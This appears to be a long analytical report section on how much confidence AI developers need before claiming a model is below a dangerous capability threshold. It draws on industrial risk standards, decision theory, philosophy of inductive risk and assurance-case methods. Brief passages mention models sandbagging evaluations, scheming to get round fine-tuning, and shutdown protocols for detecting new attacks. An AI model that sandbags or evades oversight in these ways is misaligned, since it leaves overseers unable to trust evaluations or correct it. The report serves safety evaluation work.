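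They also suggest borrowing safety integrity levels. A developer would use a risk assessment to set a target level, then work out how much risk reduction that level requires and how to achieve it. They see a "potential analogue" in Google's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and recommend industry standards, similar to those carmakers have, for the individual hazards these levels cover. But they set no failure rates, and they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

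SILs only slightly resemble Google's Critical Capability Levels. A SIL describes how reliable a protection must be, whereas a Critical Capability Level describes how dangerous a model has become. In the pressure vessel example, finding that a model has reached a critical level is like finding that the vessel can burst. That finding is a reason to install a shutdown system, but it doesn't determine how often the system may fail.

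Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are closer to SILs. They are graded sets of safeguards, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. More dangerous models need a higher level, which, like a higher SIL, requires stricter working methods. But the levels have no target failure rates, and Anthropic wrote them itself, whereas SILs come from a standard that many companies and regulators share.

Meta's example cut-offs for biological safeguards do contain numbers: 80% safe responses, or 40% under typical attempts at a bypass. Read as probabilities of failure on demand, these are 20% and 60%, both too high for SIL 1. (The comparison is rough, because one unsafe answer is seldom enough for an attack.)

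All these levels apply to models or safeguards, not to the evaluation used to decide whether the safeguards are needed. A real counterpart to a SIL would set a maximum false-negative rate for the evaluation at each threshold, and the statistical confidence with which the company must show that the evaluation meets it. It would also prescribe methods, such as fine-tuning on correct examples, blind trials with planted models and assessment by an independent team. Engineers in older industries can accept prescribed methods partly in place of measured failure rates because they have decades of experience with them. AI evaluators don't yet know which of their methods deserve that trust, so for now they would need the trials with planted models as well.

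## How should required confidence rise with the severity of harm?

Before engineers can choose a safety integrity level, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. An AI company faces the same decision when deciding how sure it must be that a model is below a capability threshold. The simplest approach is to compare the harm from adding safeguards the model doesn't need with the harm from omitting ones it does.

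### The expected-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of needless safeguards. Let *L* be the expected loss from releasing an above-threshold model without them, over and above what the same model would cost with them. If the safeguards would prevent $1.1 billion of expected harm and cost $100 million, *L* is $1 billion. It includes harm to everyone, not just to the company. The argument has four premises:

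1. The company must release the model either with the safeguards or without them.
2. Someone can estimate *p*, the probability that the below-threshold claim is wrong.
3. *C* and *L* are measurable in the same units, such as dollars.
4. The company should choose the option with the lower expected loss.

Leaving off the safeguards has an expected loss of *pL*, and adding them has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The company should therefore act on the below-threshold claim only if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

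*p* < *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is $100 million, the limits are:

| Expected loss *L* | Highest acceptable error probability | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 99% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the earlier example, a model with a 20% prior still had a 7.7% error probability after passing its test. That is just low enough if *L* is $1 billion, but 77 times too high if *L* is $100 billion.

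The first premise is usually false, because a company can also keep testing. With an error probability of 7.7% and *L* at $1 billion, the rule allows release without safeguards, but the expected loss would still be $77 million, so a perfect test would be worth up to that much.

Companies can also choose cheaper safeguards. Suppose monitoring costs $1 million and would prevent half of the $1.1 billion of harm. It is worth adding whenever the error probability is above about 0.2%. A company can therefore add cheap safeguards while a dangerous capability is still unlikely and expensive ones as the probability rises, instead of starting them all at a single limit.

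### Who should decide how much evidence is enough?

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should consider the harm a mistake would cause when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

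On this view, an evaluator who writes that a model is below a threshold has judged that the chance of being wrong is small enough, and that judgment depends on how bad the evaluator thinks a catastrophe would be.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard would deny the monkeys a vaccine that was good enough for them. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability, and that the doctor and the vet should each decide whether to use the vaccine.

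The same is true of AI models. A 1% chance that a hypothetical model, Larch, is above its biological threshold might be acceptable while only forty vetted laboratories can use it, but not once anyone can download it. Decision-makers can use the 1% figure in both cases, unlike the verdict "below the threshold". If companies followed Jeffrey's approach, evaluators would report *p*, and executives or regulators would supply *C* and *L*.

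Rudner had anticipated this proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires judging how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists have to accept hypotheses of that kind either. But he admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, and that it was unlike ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

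Douglas raised a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make many decisions before they have a probability to report, and those decisions also favour one kind of error over the other. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its regulations as a result. Calling every borderline growth harmless tends to underestimate the danger to the public, while calling them all cancerous tends to cause needless regulation. Officials who see only the final count can't tell which way the pathologists leaned.

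AI evaluations also produce borderline results. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored below or above the preset cutoff depending on whether its refusals counted as correct. If OpenAI had reported only one score, it would have made part of the safety decision for the reader.

Philosophers still dispute whether Douglas's argument defeats Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's division of labour is a good aim for AI companies, but Douglas's examples show that a single probability is not enough to achieve it. Evaluators should also report how the probability would change if they had decided the borderline cases the other way. If they tell an executive only "8%", when counting refusals as successes would give 15%, they have already partly made the executive's decision.

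### Two rules from industrial regulation

British law is stricter than the expected-loss rule because it requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Since Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949, the courts have held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, has no formula for gross disproportion, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb. For risks to the public, they expect employers to spend up to twice the value of the benefit when the risk is low and up to ten times that value when it is high. ONR, the nuclear regulator, doesn't consider whether the company can afford the measure.

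With a factor of ten, a company would have to spend $100 million on safeguards if they prevented at least $10 million of expected harm. If *L* were $1 billion, the highest acceptable error probability would fall from 9.1% to 0.9%.

Regulators can also limit how often accidents of a given size may happen, whatever prevention costs. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen at a major industrial site more than once in 5,000 years. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form of such limits. The yearly probability of an accident that kills *n* or more people must not exceed:

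*K*/*n*<sup>*α*</sup>

*K* determines how strict the limit is overall, and *α* determines how fast it tightens as deaths rise. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely if *α* is 1, and a hundred times less likely if *α* is 2. The Netherlands uses an *α* of 2 and a *K* of 0.001 for each industrial installation. HSE sets a limit for only one number of deaths, but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended that limit to other numbers with an *α* of 1, which implies a *K* of 0.01.

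To apply these rules to an AI model, suppose that an above-threshold model without safeguards has a 1% chance each year of enabling a deadly attack, and that safeguards costing $100 million a year would prevent it. The withdrawn guidance valued each death avoided at £1.65 million in 2008, or about $3 million at the time. The highest acceptable error probabilities are then:

| Deaths in the attack | Costs may equal benefits | Costs may be ten times benefits | British limit (*α* = 1) | Dutch limit (*α* = 2) |
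|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any | Any | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Any | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

"Any" means the safeguards would not be worth their cost even if the model were certainly above the threshold. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the company could need no confidence, 67%, 99.9% or 99.99999%, depending on the rule.

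The differences arise partly because the two limits ignore cost, while an ordinary cost-benefit test includes it. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected ten deaths, worth $30 million at the British valuation, so $100 million of safeguards would fail that test. In Britain, a company would have to meet the limit and then continue to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

The required confidence also depends on who can use the model. If the company offered it only to vetted laboratories, and the chance of an attack were 1 in 100,000 a year, the British limit for 1,000 deaths would allow release even if the model were certainly above the threshold. If the company published the weights and the chance rose to 1 in 50 a year, the error probability could not exceed 1 in 2,000.

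The case for the steeper Dutch limit is that the public minds one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE noted that recent research had questioned such formulas, and preferred to use the expected number of deaths. A disaster with a million deaths might well do more than a thousand times the damage of one with a thousand, because it could overwhelm hospitals and governments. But a company can include that extra damage in *L*, where others can examine the estimate. The Dutch limit was also meant for chemical plants and similar sites. For a million deaths, it requires an error probability so low that no evaluation could plausibly demonstrate it.

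### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Under their approach, a company would trace the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, then find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold. Their example of a risk threshold is that an AI system must not make cybercriminals more than *Y* percentage points more likely to cause *X* amount of damage. They do not suggest values for *X* and *Y*.

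They say that whoever sets the limit has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how many false positives to accept to avoid a false negative. They recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. As long as risk estimates remain unreliable, they think a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. If a model exceeded one, for example, the company might have to notify a regulator or run more tests.

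A limit also needs a defined scope. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company would also have to say whether its limit applied to one capability or to all of them, and to one model or to everything it had released.

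Risk limits from other industries vary too widely to determine how confident a claim should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. With these limits, the highest acceptable error probability in the example above would range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion.

Later work has not narrowed this range. The Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 that risk thresholds are the most direct kind of threshold, but said that setting them would require discussion among developers, regulators and others. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list how to determine acceptable risk as an unsolved problem and deliberately propose no solutions. Neither document gives a figure.

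Companies could start without a complete theory. Stelling and colleagues give partial credit to a company that describes a harmful scenario in words and attaches a probability to it. OpenAI's newer framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as severe, and HSE's limit for accidents of about that size is 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI could adopt that probability or explain why its models should meet a different one. HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, so the number would be a starting point for debate.

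### Marginal risk and rival releases

If criminals could do the same damage with a rival's model, a company might argue that its own release adds little harm. This argument is about marginal risk, the increase in risk that a release causes, and it lowers *L* in the expected-loss rule. Suppose a model would cause $12 billion of expected harm over a year, but a rival will release an equally dangerous one after a month. If the rival's model would then cause the same harm anyway, only the first month's $1 billion counts. Safeguards costing $100 million then become worth adding when the error probability reaches 10%, instead of 0.8%.

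Koessler and colleagues consider marginal risk the right measure for dangers that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. They would measure the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they point out that the baseline is unclear. It could be a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world that also includes models that rivals are expected to release.

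The last of these baselines could lead to a disaster that every company blames on the others. If two companies each assume that the other will release a dangerous model, each can claim that its own release makes little difference, and both will release. A company that relies on this argument should at least have evidence that its rival's model has the capability and will be available without safeguards.

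Comparing each new model's risk only with that of existing models can also hide a gradual increase. Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of a major attack by 0.05 percentage points, and the company allows an increase of 0.1 points over the previous model. Twenty releases would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by one percentage point. A company can avoid this by also limiting the total increase since a fixed date.

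### Unknown losses, costly safeguards and authority

Nobody knows *L* precisely, but a company may only need to know whether it is above a certain threshold. If the error probability is 7.7% and safeguards cost $100 million, the safeguards are worth adding when *L* is above $1.2 billion. A company that can't tell which side of that figure *L* is on should use the average of the possible values rather than the most convenient one. If *L* is equally likely to be $1 billion or $100 billion, the average is about $50 billion and the limit on the error probability is 0.2%, much closer to the limit for $100 billion than to the limit for $1 billion.

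The problem is harder if *L* has no upper bound, as some people believe of human extinction, because any error probability above zero would then be too high. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone can justify almost any demand by claiming that a refusal has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that larger possible disasters should require less evidence before people act, replies that this objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". That is a fair reply about AI in general, but the probability that one particular model is above one particular threshold may be tiny. For such a claim, the company should also estimate how likely extinction would be if the model were above the threshold, instead of assuming that it would be certain.

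Needless safeguards can also lead to deaths and lost knowledge. If checks slow down biologists or people who defend computer systems, *C* includes the delays in finding treatments and the attacks that defenders fail to stop. Suppose safeguards would prevent $100 billion of expected harm. If they cost $100 million, they are worth adding once the error probability reaches 0.1%, but if they cost $10 billion, the error probability would have to reach 10%. *How safe is safe enough?* makes a related objection in its thesis propositions, that many versions of the precautionary principle contain biases a utilitarian could not defend. This is a good reason to estimate *C* honestly and to include effects on people outside the company.

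Companies also have the opposite bias, because they pay for safeguards while outsiders suffer most of the harm. A company that expected to pay for only 1% of a $100 billion loss would find $100 million of safeguards worthwhile only if the probability of error were at least about 10%, while society would want them at 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy than companies to set the limit.

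No group of experts has the authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, but governments have made such decisions before. HSE based its limit for 50 deaths on a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Until a government does something similar for AI, companies will keep setting limits implicitly each time they release a model. If they published the values of *C* and *L* behind these decisions, others could at least challenge those values.

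### The chance that the argument is wrong

A company could seem to meet even a very strict limit by calculating a tiny error probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number is rarely believable. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

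P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The same reasoning could justify Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk. A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million.

An argument that a dangerous capability is absent can fail because of an inadequate theory, a poor model of the situation or a mistake in the calculation. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors,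 mostly in rounding and transcription.

Suppose a company's tests imply an error probability of 0.01% for a below-threshold claim, but there is a 1% chance that the tests measured the wrong ability. If they did, the company has learned nothing from them, and the probability that the model is above the threshold is still the experts' prior of 20%. The overall error probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.21%. No number of further attempts at the same tasks could bring it below 0.2%.

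To get lower, the company needs a second argument that could hold even if the first is flawed, such as a long trial in which experts try to use the model for the real task. If that argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The contribution from flawed arguments would then fall from 0.2% to 0.002%.

When a risk estimate is close to zero, a flaw in it can mean that the true risk is far higher, but at most slightly lower. Correcting for possible flaws matters much less for ordinary risks. If the company's tests had implied an error probability of 7.7%, a 1% chance that the company had learned nothing from them would raise it only to 7.8%.

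*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could destroy the Earth. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment was mistaken, and treats this as roughly the ceiling on the risk. The best estimate could be far lower, because the collider might be safe even if the assessment was wrong. For an AI model with a 20% prior, the ceiling and the estimate are much closer.

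### Treating the threshold as crossed when in doubt

A company can avoid these calculations by treating a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. Taken literally, this rule allows no chance of error, so the company would have to add safeguards to every model. In practice, companies do conclude that some models have not crossed a threshold, so they must accept some chance of error.

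The literal rule resembles minimax, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If a catastrophe would be worse than the burden of the safeguards, minimax requires the safeguards whether the chance of catastrophe is 50% or one in a trillion. Jeffrey called minimax an unprofitable extreme of caution when used as a general policy. He thought it was sometimes appropriate, but said that nobody had explained when.

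The expected-loss rule and Ord and colleagues' argument together give a partial answer. In the example above, a single line of evidence could not bring the error probability below 0.2%. If safeguards cost $100 million, the expected loss from a 0.2% chance of error exceeds that cost whenever *L* is above about $50 billion. For losses that large, the company should use the safeguards until it has independent evidence that the model is below the threshold. It can decide this without knowing exactly how large *L* is.

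For smaller losses, the cautious rule can be wasteful. If *L* is $1 billion and the error probability is 1%, the company would incur an expected $99 million in needless costs to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. But if the company has already built the safeguards for another model and extending them to a new one costs only $5 million, they are worth adding at any error probability above 0.5%.

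## How should confidence in a whole argument be stated and checked?

A company's claim that a model is below a capability threshold usually rests on more than a test result. The company also has to argue that the test covered the right tasks, that the evaluators got the model to perform as well as an attacker could, and that nothing important will change before the next test. Each step is uncertain, so confidence in the whole argument depends on how these uncertainties combine. Outsiders need to know how confident the company is and whether anyone else has checked the argument.

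### Combining several uncertain steps

Suppose a model has failed a set of hacking tasks, and its developer's safety case rests on three further claims:

1. Any model that could carry out the dangerous attack could also do the test tasks (95% confidence).
2. The evaluators elicited the model's abilities as well as attackers could (90%).
3. Attackers will not get much better tools before the next test (80%).

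If the argument needs all three claims and their errors are independent, the probability that it holds is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, which is lower than the 80% confidence in the weakest claim. A fourth necessary claim at 90% would lower it to 62%.

The 68% is the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the model is below the threshold. If the model had a 20% chance of being above the threshold before testing, and a failed argument leaves that figure unchanged, the probability that the argument fails and the model is above the threshold is 0.316 × 0.2, or about 6.3%. It would be higher if the argument failed for a reason connected with the danger, such as sandbagging by the model.

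Errors often have a shared cause. For example, one team may have based all three claims on the same mistaken idea of how attackers work. Suppose such a mistake has a 4% chance of occurring and would make all three claims false, and that any other errors are independent. If the developer's confidence in each claim stays the same, the probability that all three are true rises to 74%, because the errors now tend to occur together.

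A shared cause has the opposite effect when the claims are alternatives. Suppose the developer had three separate arguments, with the same confidence levels of 95%, 90% and 80%, and any one of them would be enough on its own.

| How the errors are related | Confidence if all three are needed | Confidence if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 65% | 100% |
| They are independent | 68% | 99.9% |
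| They have a 4% chance of a shared cause | 74% | 96% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 80% | 95% |

If the errors are independent, all three arguments fail once in 1,000 cases. With the shared cause, they all fail about once in 25. A company that assumes independence will therefore be too pessimistic about a long chain of necessary steps and too optimistic about backup arguments.

### A cyber argument worked through

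In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for part of a more realistic argument using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds a positive case, in which each claim follows logically from the ones below it and the lowest claims rest on evidence. Then the developer and outside critics look for defeaters, which are specific doubts about a claim, its evidence or the link between them. The developer must answer each defeater or change the system or the argument. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Assurance 2.0 allows probabilities only once the logic is sound.

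Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a published template for a cyber inability argument. The template's main claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim has two parts. The first is that the system, even without safeguards, would not help attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for offering evidence for the second part without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

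Barrett and colleagues filled in an argument for that second part. Evaluators cannot test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on noticing one early and shutting the system down. In the example, the developer claims this will take at most seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline.

Each of these steps needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues gave them invented probabilities:

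| Step | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay is a seventh element, at 80%. Multiplying all the percentages gives about 17%. This calculation, the product method, assumes that the errors are independent.

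Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method, the sum of doubts, which adds up the chances that each element is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so Barrett and colleagues round the negative result up to zero. The method's result is a valid lower bound however the errors are related, although they write that this method also assumes independence.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence each element would need. For 95% confidence in all seven elements together, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each one, by either method. A case with 50 elements would need about 99.9% in each by the product method. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels for claims about the future, such as whether executives would really shut down a profitable system.

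### Where the probabilities came from

For judgements like these, forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies produced up to five rounds of estimates, with the process ending early if the estimates roughly agreed.

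The researchers first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme probabilities.

They then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be a valid objection. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the worries that serious attacks may stay secret and that evaluators under pressure may bias their choice of tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models would scheme and get round fine-tuning.

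The panel's answers changed little over ten repetitions, which Barrett and colleagues value because third parties could reproduce the estimates. But copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. The panel also gave almost the same probability to seven very different doubts, which suggests that it could hardly tell them apart. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

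The probabilities were more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. One defeater was that new kinds of attack had previously gone unnoticed for weeks. If the developer could refute it and raise the detection probability from 60% to 85%, confidence in the whole fragment would rise from 17% to 25%. Refuting a second defeater, that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol, would raise overall confidence only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues would first address doubts that threaten the argument's logic, then those that would force large changes, and rank the rest by likelihood, effect and the work required.

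They found it hardest to deal with doubts that nobody could remove. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment before anyone accepts such a doubt, but the harm from an unknown kind of attack that might go unnoticed is hard to estimate. The method also sets no threshold for how much evidence or confidence is enough.

Barrett and colleagues still recommend that developers assess confidence in this systematic way as models become more dangerous, and they call for standard guidelines. They also want people outside the company to try to refute each safety case. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm if a prosecutor argues the other side. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch.

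For executives, they suggest a diagram showing the quality of the evidence and the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence. They also suggest stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because people may take more risks when they hear "90% safe" than "10% unsafe".

### Objections to numerical confidence

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. A 2017 review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, cited by Barrett and colleagues, found that proposed methods for quantifying confidence could give implausible results. The methods' supporters had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Of 19 practitioners interviewed for a later study, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

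The product method also penalises thoroughness. A developer who lists 50 necessary assumptions, each 99% certain, gets a confidence of 61%. A careless rival who lists only five of them gets 95%, even though the rival's argument also depends on the other 45.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate probabilities only for arguments whose logic has already passed inspection, and that their methods are conservative. They let assessors raise a result to reward a more detailed argument, although Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective. But Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the absolute values mean little, and they recommend using them mainly to compare versions of an argument, and mainly for less critical systems. This considerably weakens the case for using the method on AI capability thresholds, which companies reserve for the gravest harms.

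Their more promising suggestion, for cases where the probability itself matters, is to put it inside the claim. A developer could claim that the probability of losses above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage, and would then have to argue for that percentage directly. This would replace asserting that a system poses no unacceptable risk and then estimating confidence in the whole argument. For a below-threshold claim, the developer could make the argument with Bayes' theorem, using a prior, a false-negative rate and a false-positive rate. These are hard to estimate, but critics can dispute three numbers more easily than fifty.

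Another objection is to safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for a fixed conclusion may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, but they agree that a bad one can become "paper safety", an exercise in rubber-stamping. A serious search for defeaters might prevent that, though stating a numerical confidence would not.

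### Numbers, calibrated words and labels

Companies could avoid false precision by stating their confidence in words instead of numbers, but readers may interpret the words very differently. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent meant a chance of about 65%. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked them what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

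Some organisations have since set fixed meanings for such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the US intelligence community use different scales.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
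| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A 15% chance that a model is above a threshold would be "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. A company that uses such terms should therefore publish the probability range each one stands for.

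Neither scale is fine enough for the most dangerous capabilities. The expected-loss rule may limit the error probability to 1% or 0.1%, depending on the harm. The IPCC would call both "exceptionally unlikely", and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. A scale for below-threshold claims would need more bands below 1%, perhaps a factor of ten apart like safety integrity levels.

The IPCC and American intelligence analysts both separate the probability of an event from the quality of the judgement. The IPCC grades its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. The analysts rate their confidence low, moderate or high, and their rules forbid putting this rating in the same sentence as a probability, because readers confuse the two. AI evaluators need to make the same distinction, since an error probability of 5%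 might come from a large blind trial or from one person's guess. Evaluators could show the difference with a range, such as 3% to 8% for the trial and 0.5% to 30% for the guess.

An unscaled label such as Anthropic's "very low" has no agreed meaning, so no later evidence can show that it was wrong. Words tied to defined probability ranges are better and may be enough for a summary, but anyone who has to compare an error probability with a limit needs a number.

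### What a full claim should state

Suppose a company announces, "We tested our new model, Rowan, extensively and found that it poses a low risk in cybersecurity." The announcement doesn't specify what Rowan cannot do, for whom the risk is low, or how likely the company is to be wrong. The invented entries below turn it into a claim others could check.

| Element | The claim about Rowan |
|---|---|
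| Model version | Rowan 2.1, as released on 1 March, with web access and standard coding tools |
| Threshold | Breaks into well-defended company networks without expert help |
| Threat actor | A criminal group of up to five people with $100,000 and no access to the weights |
| Elicitation effort | 60 tasks, ten attempts at each, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, on a version fine-tuned on correct examples and trained not to refuse |
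| False-negative rate and its basis | 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. In a blind trial, evaluators missed 4 of 40 planted models. We doubled that rate because real models may hide abilities in other ways |
| Error probability | 1.2%, with a range of 0.2% to 4.7% |
| Required level and its reason | Below 5%, because safeguards would cost $50 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if Rowan were above the threshold |
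| Expiry | After six months, or at once if we retrain Rowan, if its weights leave our servers, or if anyone raises its test score by 10 points |
| Who checked | An outside group ran the blind trial and read the raw transcripts. It did not check our estimates of cost and harm |

The company should publish the error probability with two other numbers it depends on. One is the prior probability that the model has the capability, which outside experts put at 5% before the tests, with a range of 2% to 10%. The other is the false-positive rate, which was 10% in the same trial. With these numbers and the false-negative rate, Bayes' theorem gives an error probability of 1.2%. The lower end of the range for this error probability uses the lowest prior and the lowest false-negative rate, and the upper end uses the highest of each.

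Readers need the prior to judge how much the testing contributed. In the main example, a clean test raised confidence from 80% to 92.3%, so most of the final figure came from what the experts already believed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by how much it changes a probability, not by how high the probability ends up.

Rowan passes because even the top of its range is below the 5% limit. If the company wanted to publish the weights and the expected loss *L* rose to $10 billion, the limit would fall to 0.5% and the same evidence would not be enough. The company's announcement can still be short: "We think there is about a 1% chance that Rowan is above our cyber threshold, and at most 5%." Anyone who wants to challenge that estimate can check the table.

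A dishonest or careless company could fill in every row with bad numbers. The doubling of the false-negative rate is a guess, and so is much of the $1 billion. But critics could say which number they rejected and recalculate the result. They could also check later how often claims with a stated 1% error probability were wrong.

### Reproducibility standards and OpenAI's guidelines

Researchers can check a claim best if they can repeat the work behind it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes rules for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It criticizes developers for usually disclosing less about a claim that a model is safe enough to release than about an ordinary benchmark score, which it calls an "evidential inversion". Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report for Claude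 Mythos Preview, even though it published unusually detailed reports on the model and outside groups ran their own evaluations.

Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper, including any claim that a model is below a threshold. For each, they would state its scope, the material a reader would need to evaluate it, and any uncertainty that comes from limited access, elicitation choices or differences between test and use. They would then place the claim in one of three tiers:

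| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only |

Authors could not use restricted evidence to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, so that authors would not keep harmless material secret to avoid scrutiny.

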